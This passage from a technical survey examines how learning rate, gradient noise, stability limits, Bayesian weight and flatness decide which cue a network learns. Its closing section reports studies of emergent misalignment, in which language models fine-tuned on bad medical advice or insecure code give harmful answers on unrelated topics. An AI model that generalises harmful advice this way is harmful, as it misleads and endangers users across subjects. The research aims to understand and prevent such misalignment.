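In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that larger learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across many datasets, including coloured digits and pairs of digits where one is brighter. They trained most networks until they classified every training image correctly. On coloured digits, networks trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 both relied on colour early in training, but only those trained at 0.1 later stopped relying on it.

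Their explanation is that a large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in the shortcut. This does not involve hops between valleys. With cross-entropy loss, confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose 2.5% of the examples contradict the shortcut and the network prefers the shortcut's answer by a margin of 1. The contradicting examples then account for about 10% of the loss. At a margin of 5 they account for about 95%, and most of the gradient works against the shortcut. In experiments on several datasets, networks in which these examples reached a larger share of the loss did better once the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

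Since a larger learning rate also increases gradient noise, Barsbey and colleagues compared it with other settings, including batch size. Large learning rates matched or beat the other settings on a combination of cue use, accuracy without the shortcut and ease of compression. This fits their account better than one based on noise alone, though noise may still contribute.

This mechanism requires training examples that contradict the shortcut. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 that varied the correlation between an added shortcut and the label, with weight decay fixed. Accuracy on clean images was 78.2% when the correlation was 0.5 and 58.5% when it was 0.95. At a correlation of 1, the network never switched from the shortcut to the objects, and accuracy was 10.2%, about the level of random guessing among ten classes.

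The choice of cue is not always settled early in training either. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models that can learn either a rule based on sentence structure or one based on word order. With some random seeds, a model settled on one rule, but with others its accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules kept rising and falling during training. Its training loss and its accuracy on familiar sentences stayed stable, so those two measures alone would not have revealed the swings.

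In the transformers that Yang and Park trained on the geography of cities, generalisation depended much more on the pretraining seed than on the fine-tuning seed. They fine-tuned each of seven pretrained copies with 14 different seeds, and the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in generalisation. Large differences also remained among 266 copies fine-tuned from checkpoints with almost the same pretraining loss, so the differences did not arise simply because some copies had learned more during pretraining.

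### How to date the choice of cue

None of these experiments branches training runs on data with two cues and measures reliance on each cue at every branching point. Such a test could use images in which shape and background both predict the label perfectly. The cues would need adjusting until a fair share of runs relied mainly on shape and a fair share on background, because if every run relied on the background, there would be no choice whose timing could be measured.

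The experiment would train, say, 100 parent runs from different initial weights and save many checkpoints of each, mostly early in training. From every checkpoint, 50 copies would continue with different data orders and one more with full-batch gradient descent. At the end, each copy would classify images in which the cues disagree, such as a cow on sand, and its cue reliance would be measured as the share of decisions that follow shape. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a similar measure for bracket sequences. Two rules fit the training data in that study, and a model's answers on sequences where the rules disagree show which one it learned.

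A few copies per checkpoint would not be enough. If 10% of the copies from a checkpoint switch to the other cue, there is a 12% chance that 20 copies all agree, but only a 0.5% chance that 50 do. The researchers would also have to report how many copies use each cue, because an average may describe hardly any actual run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results across seeds can form two separate groups, successes and failures.

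The spread among a parent's copies would show how much the parent's history has already determined their final cue. Suppose that at step 0, half the parents produce 60% shape copies and the other half 40%. The initial weights then explain only 4% of the variance in the final cue. If at step 2,000 half the parents produce only shape copies and the other half only background copies, the parent explains all of the variance, so the family has already been chosen.

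The noiseless continuations would show whether noise makes one family more likely or only changes which runs reach it. If 50 of the 100 parents reach the shape family without further noise and 65% of the noisy copies do, noise has favoured shape. If half the noisy copies also reach the shape family, but often from parents whose noiseless continuation reached the background family, noise has changed individual outcomes without favouring either cue. Repeating the test with several batch sizes at the same learning rate and number of updates would separate the effect of noise from that of step size.

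Researchers could then compare when the cue becomes fixed with when the copies become linearly connected. If the cue is fixed first, the remaining noise determines which of the regions that use that cue a copy ends up in. If there is always a barrier between copies that use different cues, researchers could search for curved low-loss paths to test whether those copies also belong to different families. If the cue still changes after the copies become linearly connected, the change happens within one low-loss region, and drift could be responsible.

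## Do criteria that compare separate solutions favour the intended cue?

Drift depends only on how sharpness changes from one point to the next, so it can't rank a shape solution against a background solution in another family. Two other criteria can, because they apply anywhere in the landscape. Dynamical stability determines which solutions training can settle at, and Bayesian statistics assigns every region of parameter space a share of the total probability. Neither depends directly on which cue a solution uses, so they favour the intended cue only if the solutions that use it happen to be flatter or simpler than the alternatives.

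### Solutions that are too sharp to settle at

As in the derivation of drift, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement from an exact fit by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h. The displacement shrinks only if h is below 2/η, so gradient descent cannot settle where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/η. At η = 0.1, the limit is 20. In a direction with curvature 25, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.5, so the parameters overshoot the exact fit and the loss rises each time.

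In the two-line landscape, the lowest sharpness is 4 on the shape line and 16 on the background line. Gradient descent can therefore settle on the shape line if η is below 0.5, but on the background line only if η is below 0.125. At η = 0.2, every solution on the background line is unstable. Drift along the line could not rule out the whole family in this way. A run that leaves the background line may reach the shape line, keep bouncing or diverge, and the stability condition does not determine which. At η = 0.01, the sharpness limit is 200, and both lines contain stable solutions. If the background line were the flatter one, a large learning rate would rule out the shape line instead.

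Mini-batches make the condition stricter, as Wu, Ma and E (2018) showed in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*. Take a single parameter at a small distance x from an exact fit, and let aᵢ be the curvature of the loss on example i, with mean a and standard deviation s across the examples. With a batch size of 1, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηaᵢ for a random example, so on average it multiplies x² by

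(1 − ηa)² + η²s².

Stability on average requires this to be at most 1, which implies that s is at most 1/η. Wu and colleagues call s the non-uniformity.

Their example has two equally sharp minima, each with an average curvature of 2. At x = 0, both training examples have curvature 2, while at x = 1 they have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8. (The paper gives half these curvatures, but its formulas imply the values used here.) With η = 0.7, gradient descent can settle at either minimum. SGD multiplies a small displacement from x = 1 by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which training example it samples, so the average squared displacement grows by 75% per step. In their simulations, SGD always left x = 1 and ended at x = 0.

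Non-uniformity could affect which cue training favours. A background solution that has memorised a few cows on sand might have very high curvature on those examples, and small batches could then make it unstable. This effect would not arise if every cow in the training set stood on grass, because there would be no exceptions to memorise.

In *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Wu and Su (2023) call a solution stable if a small displacement never grows on average. They prove that with squared loss and a batch size of 1, SGD is stable only if the trace of the Hessian is at most 2/η. Gradient descent requires only the largest eigenvalue to be within that limit, so SGD's condition can be much stricter when there are many parameters.

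A short calculation shows where the trace comes from. Start with a random displacement δ that has variance 1 in every direction, and write g for ∇fᵢ. A step on example i replaces δ with δ − ηg(g·δ), which changes its squared length by an average of

−2η|g|² + η²|g|⁴.

The first term averages −2η tr H over the examples. The second averages at least η²(tr H)², because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The displacement therefore grows on the first step if tr H exceeds 2/η. For a solution with 100 curvatures of 1, gradient descent is stable up to η = 2, but SGD can be stable only up to η = 0.02.

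In the model with a strong cue of value 2 and a weak cue of value 1, the trace is 8 for the solution that uses only the strong cue and 4 for the solution that uses only the weak cue. A learning rate between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore rules out the strong-cue solution but allows the weak-cue solution, which label noise also favours in this model.

### Stable solutions are not equally likely

Averages can mislead here because a few extreme runs can dominate them. Suppose one example multiplies a displacement by 0.5 and another by −1.4. The average squared displacement grows by about 10% per step, but in a typical run, which uses both examples equally often, the displacement shrinks by about 16% per step. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore bases its condition on the sign of a growth rate and links stability to the set of end points that training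 can reach. If shape and background solutions are both stable, the criterion shows that training can reach either one, but not how likely it is to do so.

Gradient descent doesn't end at the flattest stable solution either. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 images from FashionMNIST and measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the final solutions. It averaged 19.6 at a learning rate of η = 0.1, just below the stability limit of 20, and 3.9 at η = 0.5, just below the limit of 4. Runs at η = 5 ended at 0.4, so much flatter solutions existed. Runs stopped well short of the limit only at η = 0.01, where the average was 53.5 and the limit was 200. Wu and colleagues suggest that sharp solutions may be more common than flat ones.

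They also took a network trained by gradient descent at η = 0.1 and continued training it with SGD. The solution's non-uniformity was 45.2, well above the predicted stability limits of about 10 for a batch size of 1 and 20 for a batch size of 4. As predicted, SGD left the solution in both cases, but test accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 80.7% and 80.4%, respectively. So the stability limit can make SGD leave a solution without improving test accuracy much. These predictions are for squared loss, because the quadratic approximation breaks down for cross-entropy, where the curvature vanishes as the loss goes to zero.

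The limit can also affect what a network learns before it settles. In full-batch training, sharpness often rises to 2/η and then stays near it, a regime called the edge of stability. The weights oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, which pushes them towards lower sharpness. This resembles drift but needs no gradient noise.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested which training examples benefit. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 images and tracked four groups of 50:

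- typical images;
- ambiguous images near the boundary between the classes;
- correctly labelled images that they had altered to lie far from the other class;
- typical images with the wrong label.

When sharpness first reached 2/η, the run was split into two branches, and the learning rate was halved in one of them. This doubled that branch's sharpness limit and freed it from the constraint for a while. The branch that stayed at the limit learned the altered and mislabelled images faster, and the typical and ambiguous images more slowly.

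The altered images benefited because Kwag and colleagues had moved them all in the same direction, so their gradients lined up with the steepest direction of the loss. When they moved each image the same distance in a random direction, the advantage largely disappeared. With cross-entropy loss, only the mislabelled images benefited, because the network soon classified the altered ones confidently and their gradients faded. The stability limit therefore changes what a network learns, but the examples it helps depend on the data and the loss. Here they included mislabelled images, so there is no general reason to expect the limit to help the intended cue.

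### Bayesian weight

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior distribution over parameters and multiplies it by the probability that each parameter setting θ assigns to the data. With n training examples, this probability is e^(−nL(θ)), where the loss L(θ) is the average negative log-probability per example. The weight of a region is the integral of the product over that region. The negative logarithm of this weight is the region's free energy, so lower free energy means more weight.

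Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models whose best parameters form continuous sets. For large n it gives the free energy of a region as roughly

nL + λ log n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. The volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the lowest shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, so a larger λ means that good settings are rarer. With n examples, only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss keep much of their weight. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

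In an ordinary bowl with k directions, the loss stays within ε of its minimum over a distance of order √ε in each direction, so λ = k/2. Flat directions add nothing to λ, so a smooth family of solutions with k steep directions also has λ = k/2. Where the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, λ is smaller. For example, a loss of x⁴ has λ = ¼ instead of ½.

Suppose the shape region has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50, while the background region has a loss of 0.105 and λ = 20. The shape network fits slightly better, but fewer parameter settings achieve that fit.

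| Training examples n | Free energy, shape | Free energy, background |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 345 = 445 | 105 + 138 = 243 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 + 576 = 10,576 | 10,500 + 230 = 10,730 |

With 1,000 examples, the background region has e²⁰² times as much weight as the shape region. With 100,000, the shape region has about e¹⁵⁵ times as much as the background region. The two have equal weight at about 67,000 examples.

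The shape region eventually gets more Bayesian weight only because its loss is slightly lower, perhaps because a few cows stand on sand. If every cow stands on grass, both regions can have the same loss. The difference in free energy is then 30 log n in favour of the background, and it grows with more photographs of the same kind. When the losses are equal, Bayesian weight therefore favours the cue with the lower learning coefficient, whether or not it is the intended one.

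Flatness, in the sense of a low Hessian trace, has a much smaller effect. In the two-line landscape, both lines have zero loss and one steep direction, so λ is ½ for both. Their free energies therefore agree to this order and differ by a constant that the formula leaves out. With a uniform prior and z between −1 and 1, the shape line gets about 65% of the weight, the same share as in the long-run distribution under isotropic noise. Making one direction four times as steep reduces a region's weight by a factor of 2, whereas adding a steep direction reduces it by a factor of about √n.

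Training need not reach the families in proportion to these Bayesian weights, because it does not sample from the Bayesian distribution. Training with isotropic noise of the right strength would sample from it in the long run, but only after many crossings between families, and mini-batch noise is not isotropic. The outcome of an ordinary run therefore depends heavily on where it starts. In the two-line landscape, every run that starts at s = −0.5 and follows gradient flow ends on the background line, even though the starting point does not change the Bayesian weights.

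### The same function can be flat or sharp

To ask whether the flatter solution uses the intended cue, you need a fair way to compare flatness. On the hyperbola ab = 1, the point (10, 0.1) is about 50 times as sharp as (1, 1), although both give the same function. You can similarly rescale a two-layer linear network without changing its function by multiplying all the second-layer weights by a constant and dividing all the first-layer weights by it. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* gives the Hessian trace of such a network as a sum of two terms, one proportional to the squared size of the second layer and the other to the squared size of the first, so a large enough constant makes the trace as large as you like. Networks with ReLU neurons, which output max(0, x), can be rescaled in the same way, because multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same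 number.

Rescaling can therefore make any shape network of this kind sharper than a given background network without changing either network's function. One remedy is to compare the lowest sharpness attainable for each function. Another is to use a measure that rescaling does not affect, and Wu and Su list several. The learning coefficient λ is also unaffected by rescaling, because a smooth change of coordinates stretches volumes near a solution without changing the exponent.

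The stability condition depends on the scale of the weights, as it should, because the behaviour of gradient descent does too. At a learning rate of η = 0.02, the sharpness limit is 100, so training might settle at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 4, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 200. A learning rate rules out a function only if every setting of the weights that produces it is too sharp.

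### Does flatness go with the intended cue?

Most research on flatness measures accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, so it does not address the choice of cue. If the cows in the new photographs also stand on grass, a background network scores as well as a shape network. Wu and Su prove that stable SGD solutions generalise well for two simple types of network, but their result also concerns new examples from the same source.

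Flatness does not guarantee even this kind of generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023). In some settings flat solutions always generalise, but in others some of the flattest solutions do not. In one of these latter settings, algorithms that reduce sharpness still found solutions that generalised, so something other than sharpness must have affected which solutions they reached.

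Tests on shifted data are more relevant, because a shift can break the link between a cue and the label. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) reports such tests on image classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned image and language models, using sharpness measures that correct for rescaling. Sharpness predicted generalisation poorly and mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, the sharper models made fewer errors on shifted data.

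Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams likewise found that sharper networks were often more robust and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Juneja and colleagues found that sharpness only weakly predicted cue use in fine-tuned BERT models. These results give little support to the idea that flatness identifies the intended cue, though they don't rule out that flatness sometimes helps.

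Another approach is to train for flatness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the parameters a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, compared it with SGD on four image datasets in which two cues predict the label. After training, they fitted a new last layer to recognise each cue separately, using data in which the cues were no longer correlated. A low error means that the network had learned a good representation of the cue. SAM did as well as or better than SGD on the easier cue in every dataset, and it improved the harder one as well:

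| Dataset | Harder cue | Error after SGD | Error after SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, so the harder cue that SAM improved was the unintended one. Springer and colleagues attribute the gains to more balanced learning rather than to flatness. SAM gives the training examples more equal influence and slows the learning of cues that the network has already learned well, which leaves more error from which it can learn the others. The experiment measured which cues a new last layer could use, not which one the original classifier used. SAM may therefore keep the intended cue available without making the network rely on it.

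Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, show that SAM can even favour weak cues early in training. They analyse a two-layer network in which each cue has its own weights, trained on a single example. The weight that the model gives to cue j grows at a rate of

2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/G),

where μⱼ is the cue's strength and G measures the size of the gradient. Take two cues with strengths 1 and 2 and set ρ = 1. When G is 2.5, the weak cue grows at a rate of 1.2 and the strong one at 0.8. Without SAM the rates would be 2 and 4. If G later rises above 3, the strong cue grows faster again, and under further conditions it dominates in the end. A network that stops training early may therefore rely on a different cue from one that continues.

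Moon and colleagues also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and made heat maps of the pixels that influenced them most. Faint background areas had relatively more influence on the network trained with SAM than on the one trained by gradient descent. The comparison is only qualitative, but it shows that a method designed to find flat solutions does not necessarily make a network rely on the object.

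### Are well-structured solutions flatter?

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* argues more directly that flatness goes with desirable structure. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) call a network compositional if it handles each reusable part of a task with its own neurons, and tangled if it spreads every part over many neurons that have to work together. They argue that a small change to one neuron of a tangled network upsets several parts at once, so the loss should rise more steeply around a tangled network than around a compositional one. They state the resulting inequality between the Hessian traces without deriving it, so the argument is intuitive rather than a proof.

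They tested it on a toy task in which the input indicates which of three striped patterns are present and the network has to output their sum as a small image. A network counted as compositional if each of its first-layer neurons responded mainly to one pattern. The compositional networks had a lower Hessian trace than the non-compositional ones at every combination of width and depth they tested.

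The training set contained all eight possible combinations of the three patterns being present or absent. The two types of network therefore had almost the same outputs on every possible input, and there was no second cue they could have used instead. Do and colleagues also trained with full batches and no label noise, so gradient noise cannot explain why a run became compositional. The difference in flatness they measured is between networks that behave almost identically but solve the problem in different ways internally.

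The paper's theory also suggests that flatness and total volume may favour different solutions. It includes a formula for the maximum share of near-exact solutions that are compositional. With three patterns and two layers of six neurons each, this maximum is 0.26%, and it falls quickly as the network gets wider or deeper. However, the paper also argues that the share approaches 100% at this size, which contradicts the formula. If the formula is right, compositional solutions could each be flatter than tangled ones and still have much less Bayesian weight in total.

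### Narrow and general misalignment

In language models, two solutions can fit the same training data but behave very differently. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice often starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. Such a model has learned a general solution, although a narrow one, giving bad advice only about medicine, would also fit the training data.

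Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. They then measured how well each change to the model fitted the bad advice for its size, and how much of that fit survived random perturbations. The general solution had the lower loss and was more robust. A lower loss and a flatter surrounding region would both give more Bayesian weight to the general solution, which has the more harmful behaviour.

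The comparison shows that the outcomes differ, but not that this difference caused the choice. Training might reach the general solution because it is more robust, or because pretraining already gave the model a representation of harmful behaviour that makes this solution quick to learn, in which case the robustness would be a by-product. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the robustness or required size of one solution, keep the data and starting model fixed, and see whether more runs ended in it. The two solutions also differ in loss, so noise was not the only thing that could have decided between them. The comparison did not test whether a barrier separates them.

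*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports an experiment with 29 learning-rate schedules for fine-tuning one model on one subject. None combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour on other subjects. This fits the view that the general solution is easier to reach, but schedules of this kind may never produce a narrow solution, however sharp or flat it is.

The training data has a clearer effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmful data and scored their answers to 822 prompts. They also measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. Misalignment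 therefore spread unevenly across prompts, which a simple division into narrow and general solutions does not capture.

In another experiment, Li, Dai and colleagues kept the content of the training data but changed its format. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the material was written as computer code instead of ordinary questions and answers. Because they deliberately changed the format, this is evidence that format affects misalignment, which the comparison of finished solutions could not provide. They did not measure sharpness, so the experiment does not show whether the format works by making one solution flatter.

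The general solution also sometimes differed between training datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that separates its misaligned answers from its normal ones. In one model, the directions found after training on medical advice and after training on financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. A ranking of solutions by loss or robustness on medical advice may therefore not hold for a model that became misaligned by learning to write insecure code.
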